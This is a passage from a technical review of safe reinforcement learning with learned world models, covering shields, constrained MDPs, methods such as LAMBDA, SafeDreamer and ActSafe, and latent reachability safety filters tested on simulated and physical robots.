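The 2024 tests used Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot, here relying on camera images, steers toward goals and avoids hazards. Plain AMBS earned erratic rewards, probably because the shield kept stopping a policy that still headed for hazards. Goodall and Belardinelli therefore also penalized the policy for violations. With the simplest penalty, AMBS had 43% to 63% fewer violations than an agent with an adjustable penalty and no shield, and earned 10% to 33% less reward. These results are more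 reliable than the Atari ones because they average five training runs. But the tests included no agent with the same penalty and no shield, so it is unclear how much the shield itself contributed. The lowest total was still 9,354 violations in a million frames, or about one every 107 frames.

Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that AMBS can't match the guarantees of classical shielding, because it depends on learned components and sampling. They add that it offers few guarantees early in training, when the agent is learning everything from scratch. But they argue that a classical shield needs a model of the dynamics, so it can't be built in advance for the many real systems that lack one.

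This is a good reason to use AMBS when the alternative is no shield, but it does not make the learned model more accurate. The paper's experiments also don't test the case it describes. Every environment was a simulator whose program is an exact model, and the amount of computation ruled out the older shields on Atari. In a physical system with unknown dynamics, each of the thousands of training violations would be a real accident, and something would have to detect and label it.

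### Work since 2024

Later designs mostly give the imagined futures a smaller role or try to measure their errors. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still learns latent dynamics but does not use them to choose actions. Its shield compares a critic's estimate of future cost with the remaining budget. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) describes the trade-off for agents that choose between candidate actions. When an agent simulates H steps and then evaluates the result, the simulation error can grow by a factor of up to H. Predicting the outcome directly avoids this growth, but the agent then depends entirely on that one prediction being accurate.

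A shield can also check safety with a conventional model and use the learned one only to choose among safe actions, as the Dyna-Q shield of Jin and colleagues does in a grid world. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) proposes a similar division for robots. According to its survey of fifteen earlier systems, none combined a hard safety test with learned action scores. An error in the learned world model then makes the robot less effective but not less safe, provided the hard test uses a reliable physical model.

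Goodall and Belardinelli's recovery-based shield keeps the learned dynamics in the safety check but estimates their error. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) recompute a shield as their estimates of the transition probabilities improve. Both methods need a person to choose the state variables.

*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) points out that latent safety controllers for image-based systems assume the latent state contains the features that determine danger. If the encoder leaves one out, predicting the next latent state accurately does not help.

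*JEPA-Shield* (2026) freezes a trained encoder and its latent dynamics, then trains another network to convert each imagined future into the robot's physical movement relative to its current position. A separate model uses the current image to locate unsafe areas. Calibration widens the predicted path into a tube, and the shield keeps only the proposed actions that leave a valid backup. Converting futures into movement makes it possible to measure the relevant error, which is the distance between the predicted and actual movement at each point in the look-ahead, without showing that the model is accurate in every state. The method requires recordings labeled with the robot's true physical state, and the robot's later runs have to resemble those used for calibration.

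## Cost limits in constrained MDPs when costs are imagined

A look-ahead shield uses imagined futures to check one action at a time. An agent can also train its policy on imagined futures so that the policy itself keeps the expected cost of a run within a limit, as a constrained MDP requires. Some of the theory of constrained MDPs does not require a list of states, so it can also apply to learned latent states, provided the agent estimates expected costs correctly.

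### The classical theory

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, give the standard definition. The expected cost of a policy π is

J_C(π) = expected value of C₀ + γC₁ + γ²C₂ + …,

where C₀, C₁ and so on are the costs at successive steps and γ is the discount factor. The expected reward J(π) has the same form, and the aim is to maximize it while keeping J_C(π) at or below the limit d.

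If there are finitely many states and the transition probabilities are known, linear programming solves this problem exactly. The standard reference is Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. Instead of searching for a policy directly, the program searches for frequencies. Let ρ(s, a) be the discounted share of time that the system spends in state s while the controller takes action a. Expected reward and expected cost are both weighted sums of these frequencies, which makes the problem linear. The frequencies also have to be possible, so the time spent in each state s′ must equal the time that flows into it:

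total of ρ(s′, a) over all a = (1 − γ) × μ(s′) + γ × total of P(s′ | s, a) × ρ(s, a) over all s and a.

Here μ(s′) is the probability of starting in s′, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to s′ from s under action a. Dividing the solution's value for a state and action by its total for that state gives the probability that the policy takes that action there. If the system spends 10% of its time in a state, and 4% of its time braking in that state, the policy brakes there with probability 0.4.

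This method needs a complete list of states and the true transition probabilities. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (2021) writes the balance condition with an explicit transition matrix for each action. The cart needs 24 balance equations, not counting the crash state, but there are far too many possible camera images to list.

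The Lagrangian method does not need the list. It weights cost by a multiplier λ and looks for the policy that maximizes J(π) − λ × (J_C(π) − d), which is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The algorithm raises λ when the cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below. A good fixed value of λ is hard to guess. In one of Achiam and colleagues' tasks, a simulated four-legged robot incurred huge costs with λ fixed at 1 and never learned to earn any reward with λ fixed at 5.

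Suppose a delivery cart can take a fast route, which earns 10 but has a 2% risk of a crash, or a slow route, which earns 6 and has no risk. If the risk can be at most 1%, the best policy takes the fast route half the time and earns 8 on average. With a penalty of 100 per crash, the fast route looks better, and with a penalty of 300, the slow one does. With a penalty of 200, the Lagrangian is 8 for both routes, the same as the best policy's average earnings.

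*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the right penalty weights always give this match, even when the states are continuous. The theorem requires bounded rewards and costs, and at least one policy whose costs are strictly below the limits. The proof also relies on policies that can randomize. If the cart had to take the same route every time, it could earn only 6, leaving a gap of 2. A neural network cannot represent every policy, but the paper also shows that the gap stays small if the network can closely approximate any policy.

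Even with the right penalty, a solution can be unsafe. At a penalty of 200, always taking the fast route scores as well as the best policy but has twice the permitted risk. The theorem also assumes a single set of transition probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which the limit must hold for every probability in a range, and the duality gap is not zero. The gap vanishes when the range shrinks to a single value.

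### A bound on each update

A Lagrangian agent can exceed the limit many times while the Lagrange multiplier adjusts. Achiam and colleagues introduced constrained policy optimization (CPO), which is meant to stay close to the limit after every update. This is hard because, as *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) explains, runs of the current policy are not enough to calculate a different policy's cost.

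CPO makes an estimate from cost advantages. An action's cost advantage is the amount by which it raises or lowers expected future cost, compared with what the policy normally does in that state. The estimate ignores the fact that the new policy will visit different states, so CPO keeps the new policy close to the old one. If the average KL divergence between their action choices is at most δ, then

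J_C(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) × γ × A / (1 − γ)²,

where A is the size of the new policy's average cost advantage in the state where it is largest.

With the experiments' settings of γ = 0.995 and δ = 0.01, the permitted excess is about 5,600 × A. The cost limits in those experiments ranged from 0.1 to 10. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted total cost cannot exceed 200, so the bound rules nothing out unless A is below about 0.035.

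In experiments, CPO did much better than the bound, keeping costs close to the limit on several simulated robots. A Lagrangian agent with the same kind of updates sometimes overshot, in one case because the penalty on cost could not rise as quickly as the four-legged robot learned to run. In most tasks, Achiam and colleagues also added a safety margin to the cost, using a network that predicted the chance of entering an unsafe state within the next 5 or 20 steps. If CPO exceeds the limit by too much for an ordinary update to bring the estimated cost back within it, it makes an update that only reduces cost. *CSPO* (2026) instead aims to remove a fraction of the excess at each update, because correcting all of it in one step can be too aggressive when the estimates are noisy.

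CPO needs accurate cost estimates, but not a list of states or a transition model. It gets these estimates by running each policy in the environment, so every mistake a policy makes during training actually happens there.

All of these methods allow rare disasters, even with perfect knowledge. In Safety Gym, the usual limit is a cost of 25 per episode of 1,000 steps, with a cost of 1 for each unsafe step. A policy that stays in a hazard for the whole of one episode in every 40, and incurs no cost in the other 39, averages exactly 25 and so meets the limit. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As, Usmanova and colleagues, 2022) notes that a cost limit can be read as a bound on the probability of reaching harmful states. With a cost of 1 per unsafe step, that bound is useful only for limits below 1. A limit of 25 allows the robot to hit something in every episode. Latent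 safety filters try to prevent failure altogether, instead of limiting its average cost.

### The simulation lemma

An agent with a world model can estimate costs from imagined runs, which makes learning cheaper and potentially safer. The simulation lemma limits how wrong these estimates can be. Suppose each step costs at most 1 and the model knows the costs. Suppose also that, for every state and action, its prediction of the next state is within a total variation distance ε of the truth. Then, for any policy,

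error in expected cost ≤ γ × ε / (1 − γ)².

With γ = 0.99, the largest possible total cost is 100, so a wrong prediction can change the later cost by up to 100. The model can make such an error at every step, and the discounted number of steps at which it matters is 99. If ε is 0.001, the bound is 0.001 × 99 × 100 = 9.9. If ε is 0.01, the bound is 99, which leaves almost any total cost possible.

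The second figure is too pessimistic because it includes errors made after the imagined run has already diverged from the real one. The exact formula in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* gives worst cases of 9.0 and 49.7, and both can occur. Suppose a cart has a 0.1% chance of breaking down at each step and then costs 1 at every later step, but the model predicts that it never breaks down. The imagined cost is zero, but the true cost is 9.0, or 49.7 if the chance of breaking down is 1%.

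Most world models also have to learn the costs. If the predicted cost of each step is off by up to 0.01, this can add another 0.01 / (1 − γ) to the error, which is 1 when γ = 0.99.

*Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version of the lemma that averages the transition error over the states the policy visits inside the model. This doubles the bound, but the model no longer has to be accurate everywhere. However, measuring the error requires knowing what would really happen next in those imagined states, some of which may never occur in reality. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* avoids this problem by averaging over the states the policy visits in the real environment, but anyone who can run the policy there can also measure its cost directly.

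Training makes these errors more dangerous. An optimizer searches for policies with high reward and low predicted cost, so it tends to find policies whose cost the model underestimates. The lemma also assumes that the two systems it compares have the same states. If an encoder produces the states, another result, such as the bisimulation bounds of Gelada and colleagues, has to connect the latent model to the environment.

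### LAMBDA

LAMBDA (As et al., 2022) learns from 64-by-64-pixel camera images, using a recurrent state-space model like the one in latent shielding. A classifier predicts whether each imagined state is unsafe, and a safety critic estimates the cost beyond the 15 imagined steps. Unsafe states become rarer in the data as the agent improves, so the classifier's training gives them extra weight.

To allow for errors in the model, LAMBDA keeps a probability distribution over the model's weights and draws five versions from it. It simulates futures with all five and checks the highest cost estimate against the safety limit. It also uses the highest reward estimate, which encourages the agent to explore. LAMBDA then trains the policy with a Lagrangian method. In tests, using the highest estimates gave better safety and reward than averaging the five models.

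No theorem guarantees that the resulting policy meets the cost limit in the real environment. The method assumes that the true dynamics are among the models it could draw, and it draws only five. If one in ten plausible models predicts a collision, there is a 59% chance that all five draws miss it.

The Safety Gym tests used a limit of 25 per episode:

| Task | Cost per episode after training | Cost per 1,000 steps during training |
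|---|---|---|
| Simple robot, reaching goals | 11.2 | 34 |
| Simple robot, reaching goals among more hazards | 9.1 | 43 |
| Car, reaching goals | 23.1 | 36 |
| Simple robot, pushing a box | 21.4 | 17 |
| Simple robot, pressing buttons | 21.7 | 38 |
| Four-legged robot, reaching goals | 11.4 | 46 |

LAMBDA was the only agent tested that stayed within the cost limit of 25 in all six tasks. CPO exceeded the limit in every task, on average by 39% as much as an agent with no safety constraint. LAMBDA's final costs come from only ten test episodes per training run, so a figure such as 23.1 is close enough to the limit that sampling error could matter. During training, LAMBDA's average cost exceeded the limit in five of the six tasks. As and colleagues leave open how to satisfy the limit throughout learning.

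### SafeDreamer

Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDreamer*, aimed for almost no cost at all. Their agent extends DreamerV3 with a network that predicts the cost of each latent state and a critic that estimates later costs. One version plans at every step:

1. It imagines the results of at least 500 sequences of 15 actions.
2. It scales up the predicted cost of each sequence to the length of a full episode and compares it with the limit.
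3. If enough sequences are within the limit, it keeps the ones among them with the highest reward. Otherwise it keeps the ones with the lowest predicted cost.
4. It draws new sequences similar to those it kept, and after six rounds it carries out the first action of the resulting plan.

Another version trains a policy on imagined futures with a Lagrangian method, so it needs no planning when it runs. A third combines planning with a penalty on cost. The penalty's weight depends on the costs of real episodes, which can partly correct for a model that underestimates costs.

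SafeDreamer uses a single world model and does not explicitly account for uncertainty about it. Huang and colleagues prove no safety theorem. They wanted zero cost on image tasks but set the cost limit to 2.0, because the learned networks may predict a small positive cost even in a safe state. With a limit of zero, the planner might then reject every plan. For an episode of 1,000 steps, a limit of 2.0 means the predicted cost of a 15-step plan must be below 0.03.

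The measured costs were low. On a simulated racetrack with barriers, the version that trains a policy had an average cost of 0.43 per episode, compared with 56.4 for plain DreamerV3, but its reward was also lower, at 25.3 compared with 32.2. In a car-racing game where skidding counted as unsafe, the cost fell from 580 to 0.04 with almost no loss of reward. In a driving simulator, the car reached its destination in all ten tests at an average cost of 2.2. These averages don't show how the costs were spread across episodes. An average of 0.43 could come from brief contact in nearly half the episodes, or from long contact in one episode out of a hundred.

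When Huang and colleagues stopped training the world model to reconstruct images, the cost no longer fell. A likely reason is that the latent state then contained too little information about the hazards.

### ActSafe

*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) proves that an agent can stay within its cost limit while it is still learning. The method starts from a set of policies already known to be safe. It fits the dynamics with a Gaussian process, as recovery-based shielding does, and keeps every model that lies within the error bars. It adds a policy to the safe set only if the policy is similar enough to one already there, and the earlier policy's worst-case cost is far enough below the limit to allow for the difference.

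At first, ActSafe ignores the reward and runs the safe policies that should reveal the most about the dynamics. The new data narrow the error bars, which lowers the worst-case costs, so more policies meet the cost limit. After a fixed number of episodes, ActSafe starts optimizing for the reward.

The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost is within the limit in every episode. Its proof uses a version of the simulation lemma that replaces the unknown transition error with the Gaussian process's error bars, which are computed from the data. LAMBDA and SafeDreamer have no such error estimate. The guarantee covers only expected cost, so the actual cost of an episode can still exceed the limit.

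A second part of the theorem guarantees nearly the highest reward achievable within the reachable safe set, after enough episodes. That number grows with at least the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the length multiplies it by 64 or more. As and colleagues acknowledge that the exact algorithm is difficult to implement for continuous states and actions. Their image-based version differs from it in almost every respect:

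| | Theorem | Image-based version |
|---|---|---|
| State | The true state, which the agent observes | A latent state from camera images |
| Dynamics | A smooth function of bounded complexity, plus Gaussian noise | An ensemble of neural world models |
| Model uncertainty | Error bars that contain the true dynamics with high probability | Disagreement within the ensemble, times a hand-tuned factor |
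| Cost | A known function | A prediction from the latent state |
| Starting point | Policies known to be safe | 200,000 steps of data collection without a safety requirement |
| Safety result | Expected cost within the limit in every episode, with high probability | Measured costs only |

Disagreement within an ensemble is a weaker safeguard than a valid error bar. If none of the models was trained on a wet track, they may all predict that the brakes will work. The image-based version also relies on an optimizer that keeps each intermediate policy within the predicted limit only if the cost estimates are unbiased, and As and colleagues cannot formally ensure that they are. The optimizer still helped in practice, since replacing it with LAMBDA's Lagrangian method led the agent to break the limit during training.

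They tested the Gaussian process version on two simple simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart. It incurred no costs in ten episodes of exploration, while a version that ignored model uncertainty did. Even in the Gaussian process version, the program approximates the worst case by sampling. The pendulum's cost limit was also zero, and it incurred a cost whenever it swung too fast. Under the Gaussian noise that the theorem assumes, every policy has some chance of exceeding any speed, so none has an expected cost of exactly zero. The theorem therefore does not cover the pendulum test.

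The image-based tests used Safety Gym with the usual cost limit of 25. As and colleagues report that, after the warm-up, ActSafe had far fewer violations than LAMBDA or CPO, with slightly less reward than LAMBDA. In three harder tasks with sparse rewards, it exceeded the limit only once. The warm-up is less than 5% of the data, but it lasts 200 full episodes, and collisions in those episodes are not counted. As and colleagues suggest that a real robot could collect this data under supervision. When they trained an agent in one simulator and then changed the motor and the floor friction, it did not always remain safe without the special optimizer and the allowance for model uncertainty.

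The two teams' results conflict. Huang and colleagues reported that SafeDreamer's trained-policy version had 94.3% lower costs than LAMBDA at a similar reward. In the *ActSafe* experiments, the same version generally had higher costs and lower rewards than LAMBDA. Differences in setup could matter here, since Huang and colleagues used a cost limit of 2.0 instead of 25 and gave their agents a rear camera view as well as a forward one. Because the results are so sensitive to the setup, a low cost in one benchmark is weak evidence that costs will be low with another robot or camera.

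*VLM-SAFE* (2025) applies the approach to driving, using DreamerV3 and recorded data. The agent trains on predicted costs and on futures that the world model imagines from overhead images of the road. Because it learns offline, it causes no accidents during training, but it also gets no new experience that could reveal errors in its imagined costs. The recordings therefore have to contain enough dangerous situations for the model to learn what they look like.

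## Reachability analysis in a learned latent space

A cost limit allows failures as long as their average stays low. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is instead meant to keep the system out of every state from which failure is unavoidable. In 2025, researchers began running this analysis inside learned world models, hoping to prevent failures that are hard to describe in equations, such as spilling an open bag of sweets.

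### The exact safety value

The analysis starts with a margin function ℓ(s), which is negative when the state s is a failure. For the cart, the margin can be 5 minus the cell number, which is 0 at cell 5 and −1 at cell 6. The safety value V(s) is the lowest margin the system will ever have, starting from s, if the controller always acts as well as possible. It satisfies a fixed-point equation:

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max over actions a of V(f(s, a)) },

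where f(s, a) is the next state. The lowest margin from now on is either the present one or the lowest one after the best action.

A solver can start with V = ℓ and apply the right-hand side repeatedly until V stops changing. At cell 3 and speed 3, the cart's margin is 2, so V starts at 2. The best action there is to brake, which takes the cart to cell 5 at speed 2. The margin at (5, 2) is 0, so the first round lowers the value at (3, 3) to 0. The same round lowers the value at (5, 2) to −1, because braking there leads to cell 6, where the margin is −1. The second round therefore lowers the value at (3, 3) to −1. In every state that the cart's shield treats as safe, V is the number of cells left over after an emergency stop.

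An exact solution determines whether failure can be avoided from any given state. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) explains that if V(s) is zero or more, a policy that always picks the action with the highest next value will never reach a failure. If V(s) is negative, no policy can prevent failure. A safety filter can therefore let any task policy act freely while the next state's value is at least zero, and switch to the safe policy otherwise.

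### Five substitutions

In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) kept the form of this equation but replaced its components with learned or approximate ones. They call the result a latent safety filter.

| Exact method | Latent safety filter | What the proof loses |
|---|---|---|
| A formula for the failure set | A classifier that scores latent states | Certainty that every failure counts as one |
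| Known equations of motion | Predictions from a world model | Any known limit on the prediction error |
| The worst possible outcome of each action | The average value over predicted outcomes | Protection against unlikely outcomes |
| No discounting | A discount factor γ below 1 | The exact meaning of a positive value |
| A numerical solver on a grid | Reinforcement learning in imagined runs | Evidence that the result solves the equation |

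The classifier learns from observations that people or a simulator have labeled as failures, so it can't learn about a failure that the sensors don't show. The latent states contain 544 numbers in one experiment and about 98,000 in another, which is too many for a grid, so reinforcement learning is necessary.

Averaging can hide rare failures. Suppose again that the cart's brakes fail 1% of the time. If they fail at cell 3 and speed 2, the cart reaches (5, 2), where a crash is certain, so the worst-case value is −1. The average value is 0.97, because 99% of the outcomes are good. Nakamura and colleagues note that designers could use the worst of several sampled outcomes instead of the average.

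Discounting changes the equation to

V(z) = (1 − γ) × ℓ(z) + γ × min{ ℓ(z), max over actions of V(next z) }.

This version has a single solution that learning can converge to, but the solution is never lower than the exact value and is often higher. Suppose the margin is 1 in every state that does not yet look like a failure, and −1 in a failure. If a failure is unavoidable and k steps away, the discounted value is 1 − 2γᵏ. With γ = 0.99, that is positive for any k of 69 or more. For a robot that acts 15 times a second, the value could stay positive for more than four seconds after failure became unavoidable.

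In their manipulation experiments, Nakamura and colleagues made the filter intervene at values of 0.3 or 0.4 rather than zero. This offsets some of the optimism, but no theorem determines how large the threshold must be. They write that even a perfect solution for the latent value would give assurance only relative to the data used to train the world model and the classifier. Their implementation has no formal assurance, because all the learned components can be wrong.

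### The car, the blocks and the sweets

The first test used a simulated car that drives at constant speed and can only steer. It has to avoid a round obstacle. The car's state has just three variables, so a grid solver can compute the correct answer. The latent filter received images and the car's heading, and its world model learned from 2,000 runs of random steering. For comparison, Nakamura and colleagues trained another filter by the same reinforcement learning method, but with the true state and equations of motion:

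| | Latent filter | Filter with the true state |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe states classified as safe (share of all states) | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| Safe states classified as unsafe (share of all states) | 2.1% | 0.8% |
| F1 score | 0.984 | 0.987 |
| Safe runs from 250 states where safety is possible | 240 | 246 |

The F1 score weights both kinds of error equally, so it doesn't show that the latent filter made fewer dangerous errors. But its safe policy crashed from 10 starting states where an exact solution would never crash. The filter with the true state crashed from four, so discounting and reinforcement learning can break the guarantee even without a world model.

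In the second test, a simulated robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking either over. The arm was allowed to touch and tilt the red blocks, so a rule against contact would have been too strict. In one unsafe run, the safety value flagged the failure at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, and the classifier detected it at step 28, when they had fallen.

The comparison included SQRL, a method based on constrained MDPs that estimates the risk of a future violation and blocks actions above a risk threshold. It used the same world model and failure classifier. Each row covers 50 runs:

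| Filter | Lifted safely | Knocked a block over | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, risk threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, risk threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The latent filter had the fewest violations, but its 20% rate was only one run below the next-lowest, 22%. Its clearer advantage is that it kept violations this low while letting the robot finish. A 20% violation rate is still far from a guarantee that violations never happen.

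The third test used a physical robot arm and an open bag of Skittles. The world model learned from 1,300 runs, including 150 with intentional spills. Nakamura and colleagues created an unsafe task policy by training it to imitate people lifting the bag by its closed end, with the opening sealed during the demonstrations. With the bag open, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs. The filter reduced that to 4 of 15, and three of the four spills involved a single sweet.

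The filter also prevented spills with Skittles bags of other colors and on a black tablecloth. It failed with two kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder represented the M&M's bags as similar to the Skittles bags, but that the learned dynamics did not match how they moved.

### Treating unfamiliar predictions as failures

Gaps in the training data can make a filter too cautious or too permissive. When Nakamura and colleagues left right turns out of the car's data, the filter wrongly classified states as unsafe if avoiding the obstacle required a right turn. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows a more dangerous case. The world model was trained without data on the car entering one of the forbidden regions. It predicted that the car would drive into the region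 and then jump to a safe place, which made the action look harmless.

Their filter, UNISafe, treats unfamiliar predictions as failures. Several networks predict the next latent state, and their disagreement u measures how unfamiliar the step is. The new margin is the lower of ℓ and κ × (ε − u), where ε is a threshold and κ a scaling factor. Any step with disagreement above ε therefore has a negative margin, and the filter uses reachability analysis to avoid states that lead to such steps. u is computed for the latent state and action together, because the predicted state alone may look familiar even when the prediction is wrong.

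Conformal calibration sets the threshold ε from held-out runs. The theorem guarantees, with a chosen probability, that at least a chosen fraction of the steps in a new run from the same source will fall below ε. This limits false alarms on familiar steps, but not how many dangerous steps the filter misses, because Seo and colleagues have no labeled examples of unfamiliar steps to calibrate on.

UNISafe reduced failures in a simulated task in which a robot arm pulls the middle block from a stack of three. Across 1,000 starting positions, 41% of runs failed without a filter, 30% with the original latent filter and 20% with UNISafe. The share of unfinished runs rose from 1% to 8%. On a physical arm playing Jenga, UNISafe also had a lower failure rate than the original filter when the team replayed 50 runs that had toppled the tower.

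### Hallucination in world models

The jumping car is an example of hallucination, a plausible but false prediction. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, studied it in a model with 350 million parameters, trained on 200 simulated tasks. They distinguish three forms, each of which would affect a safety filter differently:

- **Perceptual hallucination:** The model misrepresents the current scene, for example by showing a maze with the walls of another maze. A filter would then avoid the wrong obstacles.
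- **Ignored actions:** The predicted future hardly changes when the action does, so a filter could not tell a safe action from a dangerous one.
- **Diverging scenes:** Something physically impossible happens, such as a ball in Pong jumping back into play after a point. A filter could mistake a doomed state for a safe one.

Hansen and Wang detect these errors with three signals that need no labels. The first is how much a predicted latent state changes when it is turned into an image and encoded again. The second is how much the prediction shifts while the model is generating it, and the third is how much predictions differ between random seeds. Across about 9,000 held-out sequences, each signal's correlation with the prediction error had a magnitude of about 0.8.

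They conclude that hallucination is mainly a problem of missing data. Sampling the training tasks more evenly reduced hallucination. On ten unseen tasks, adding 50 new runs per task, chosen to target likely hallucinations, raised the model's average planning score from 0.276 to 0.325. Data from expert policies raised it to 0.362. The evidence comes entirely from experiments in simulators, without a theorem. Even with a strong correlation over typical sequences, there can also be a few confident errors, which are the most likely to get past a filter.

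*Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) found errors of this kind in recurrent state-space models, the type UNISafe uses in its simulations. In simulated control tasks, imagined runs that started in unfamiliar states tended to drift back toward familiar ones. Disagreement between the networks then fell even as the predictions moved further from reality. Disagreement reliably detected a single unfamiliar step, so UNISafe may still detect the moment when a prediction goes wrong, but it is less likely to detect an error that builds up gradually.

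A safety filter also needs a model that predicts the bad outcomes that can happen, not just one that avoids impossible predictions. *MEND* (2026), which detects hallucinations and corrects the affected parts of the latent state, defines a hallucination-free prediction as one that stays within a set of valid states at every step. If "valid" means physically possible, a model that always predicts working brakes would meet this definition even if the real brakes sometimes fail.

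### Reacting to wrong predictions

A model can be confidently wrong when the environment changes after training. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) tested a simulated car that suddenly went 1.5 times as fast as in training when it entered a slippery area. The networks in UNISafe all made the same mistake, so their disagreement stayed low and the car crashed. The car also crashed with another filter, which adjusts its threshold by comparing the safety value with the target used to train it. Both numbers came from the same wrong model.

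Cao and Bansal instead compare each predicted latent state with the one the encoder infers from the next observation. Recent errors set the radius of a ball around the next prediction, and the filter uses the lowest safety value it can find inside the ball. When predictions are accurate, the ball is small and the filter rarely intervenes. In the slippery area, the errors grew and the filter steered the car away in time.

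Their theorem limits how often the prediction error exceeds the radius. With the settings for a simulated robot arm, there is at least a 95% probability that the error exceeds the radius in at most 30% + 17/T of the steps in a run of T steps. For a 100-step run, that limit is 47%. The theorem also requires new runs to be exchangeable with the calibration runs, which may not hold once the filter starts to intervene. Even an error within the radius does not guarantee safety, because the safety value is itself learned. Cao and Bansal state that the method gives no formal safety guarantee.

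The experimental evidence is stronger than the theorem. In the arm simulation, their filter had the fewest failures when the world model had only its ordinary errors. When they gave the model incorrect timing or delayed its images, UNISafe had fewer failures than their filter but often did not finish the task.

They also made 480 runs with a physical robot arm that tips a tomato into a bin, replaying successful and failed throws. With delayed images, their filter rescued at least twice as many failed throws as any other filter. Because the replayed actions were fixed in advance, these runs do not show whether a task policy could recover and finish the task after an intervention.

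### From switching to small corrections

The original latent filter either leaves an action alone or replaces it completely, which can stop a robot from finishing its task. A barrier function would allow smaller corrections, and an exact safety value is a valid barrier function. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) found in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* that learned safety values are unsuitable as barrier functions for two reasons.

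A classifier learns from yes-or-no labels, so its score tends to jump at the edge of the failure set and stay nearly flat elsewhere. The safety value has the same shape, so until the last moment all actions look about equally safe and the filter cannot identify which small correction would help. The value network also learns only from the safe policy's actions, so a policy that never grasps the bag provides no data on how risky different grasps are.

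They prove a bound that addresses the first problem. If L_ℓ is the steepest slope of the margin and L_f is the most that one step can multiply the distance between two states, then

steepest slope of V ≤ L_ℓ × max{ 1, (1 − γ) / (1 − γ × L_f) }.

The bound applies when γ × L_f is below 1, the condition Gelada and colleagues called relatively strong. It also assumes a perfectly known state and deterministic dynamics. Under these conditions, a smooth margin guarantees a smooth value, but the bound does not prove that the value is safe.

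The LatentCBF filter smooths the margin during training by penalizing slopes that are too steep or too shallow. Half of the value network's training data comes from a task policy. In 60 runs with the bag of sweets, the task policy alone spilled in 62% and succeeded in 38%. A switching filter prevented every spill but stalled in 62% of runs, so the success rate stayed at 38%. LatentCBF also prevented every spill and succeeded in 80% of runs, so its measured gain over switching was in completed tasks.

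Nakamura and colleagues say that the learned components rule out formal guarantees. In *Latent Safety Filters*, Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026) construct a system whose physical state becomes unsafe even though the latent model is exact and the barrier always indicates safety.

### Choosing the constraint at run time

All these filters have a fixed failure set, so a new constraint normally requires retraining. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user supply an image of the situation to avoid. A network trained on labeled positions measures how similar the current latent state is to that image, and this similarity replaces the classifier's score. During training, the filter's constraints are images chosen at random from the world model's data.

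Conformal calibration sets the similarity threshold so that the similarity measure recognizes at least a chosen share of failures. The guarantee covers only this measure, but the filter applies the same threshold to the safety value, assuming that errors in the value are small. Results from the simulated car suggest that they are not always small. Agrawal and colleagues calibrated the threshold to recognize 99.5% of failures, yet the filter classified 8.2% of unsafe states as safe. The original type of filter, trained for a single obstacle, misclassified 4.1% of them.

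AnySafe's safe policy kept the car safe when it started from 92.4% of the states where safety was possible, about the same as the single-obstacle filter's 90.8%. On a physical arm that sweeps objects across a table, AnySafe enforced new forbidden areas more reliably than three fixed filters. AnySafe works only for constraint images like those in the world model's training data. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) extends this line of work to constraints expressed in language.

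### A separate encoder for safety

A better safety value or threshold cannot recover information that the encoder has discarded. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) tests this in a simulated maze where a ball has to avoid walls and a movable block. It uses 600 pairs of scenes that differ only in the block's position, so that the same action is safe in one scene and dangerous in the other. The block was visible in every image, but a filter built on the world model's latent state told the two scenes apart in 0% of pairs. Adding safety labels to the world model's training raised this to 10%, and using a separate encoder trained only on safety labels raised it to 86%.

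They calibrated all three filters to accept at most 2% of dangerous actions. Their theorem guarantees this rate for new actions that are exchangeable with the calibration data, however poor the encoder is. It also limits the chance of leaving the set of recoverable states to 2% per step, if the backup policy, here braking, works from every such state. The bound does not cover a whole run, and the calibration data came from random actions rather than from the planner whose actions the filter checks.

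The filter on the world model's latent state accepted about 2% of dangerous actions overall, but 15.3% of those that were dangerous because of the block. The separate encoder's filter accepted 2.9% of the actions that were dangerous because of the block. It also refused fewer safe actions, 16% compared with 30%.

A second theorem explains part of this difference. It applies to a filter that groups similar latent states and actions into cells and makes one decision per cell. To reject every dangerous action in the data, such a filter must also reject every safe action that shares a cell with a dangerous one. With the world model's latent state, 96% to 97% of safe actions shared a cell with a dangerous one, compared with 44% to 46% with the separate encoder. The trained filters can make distinctions within a cell, so these percentages do not limit their performance.

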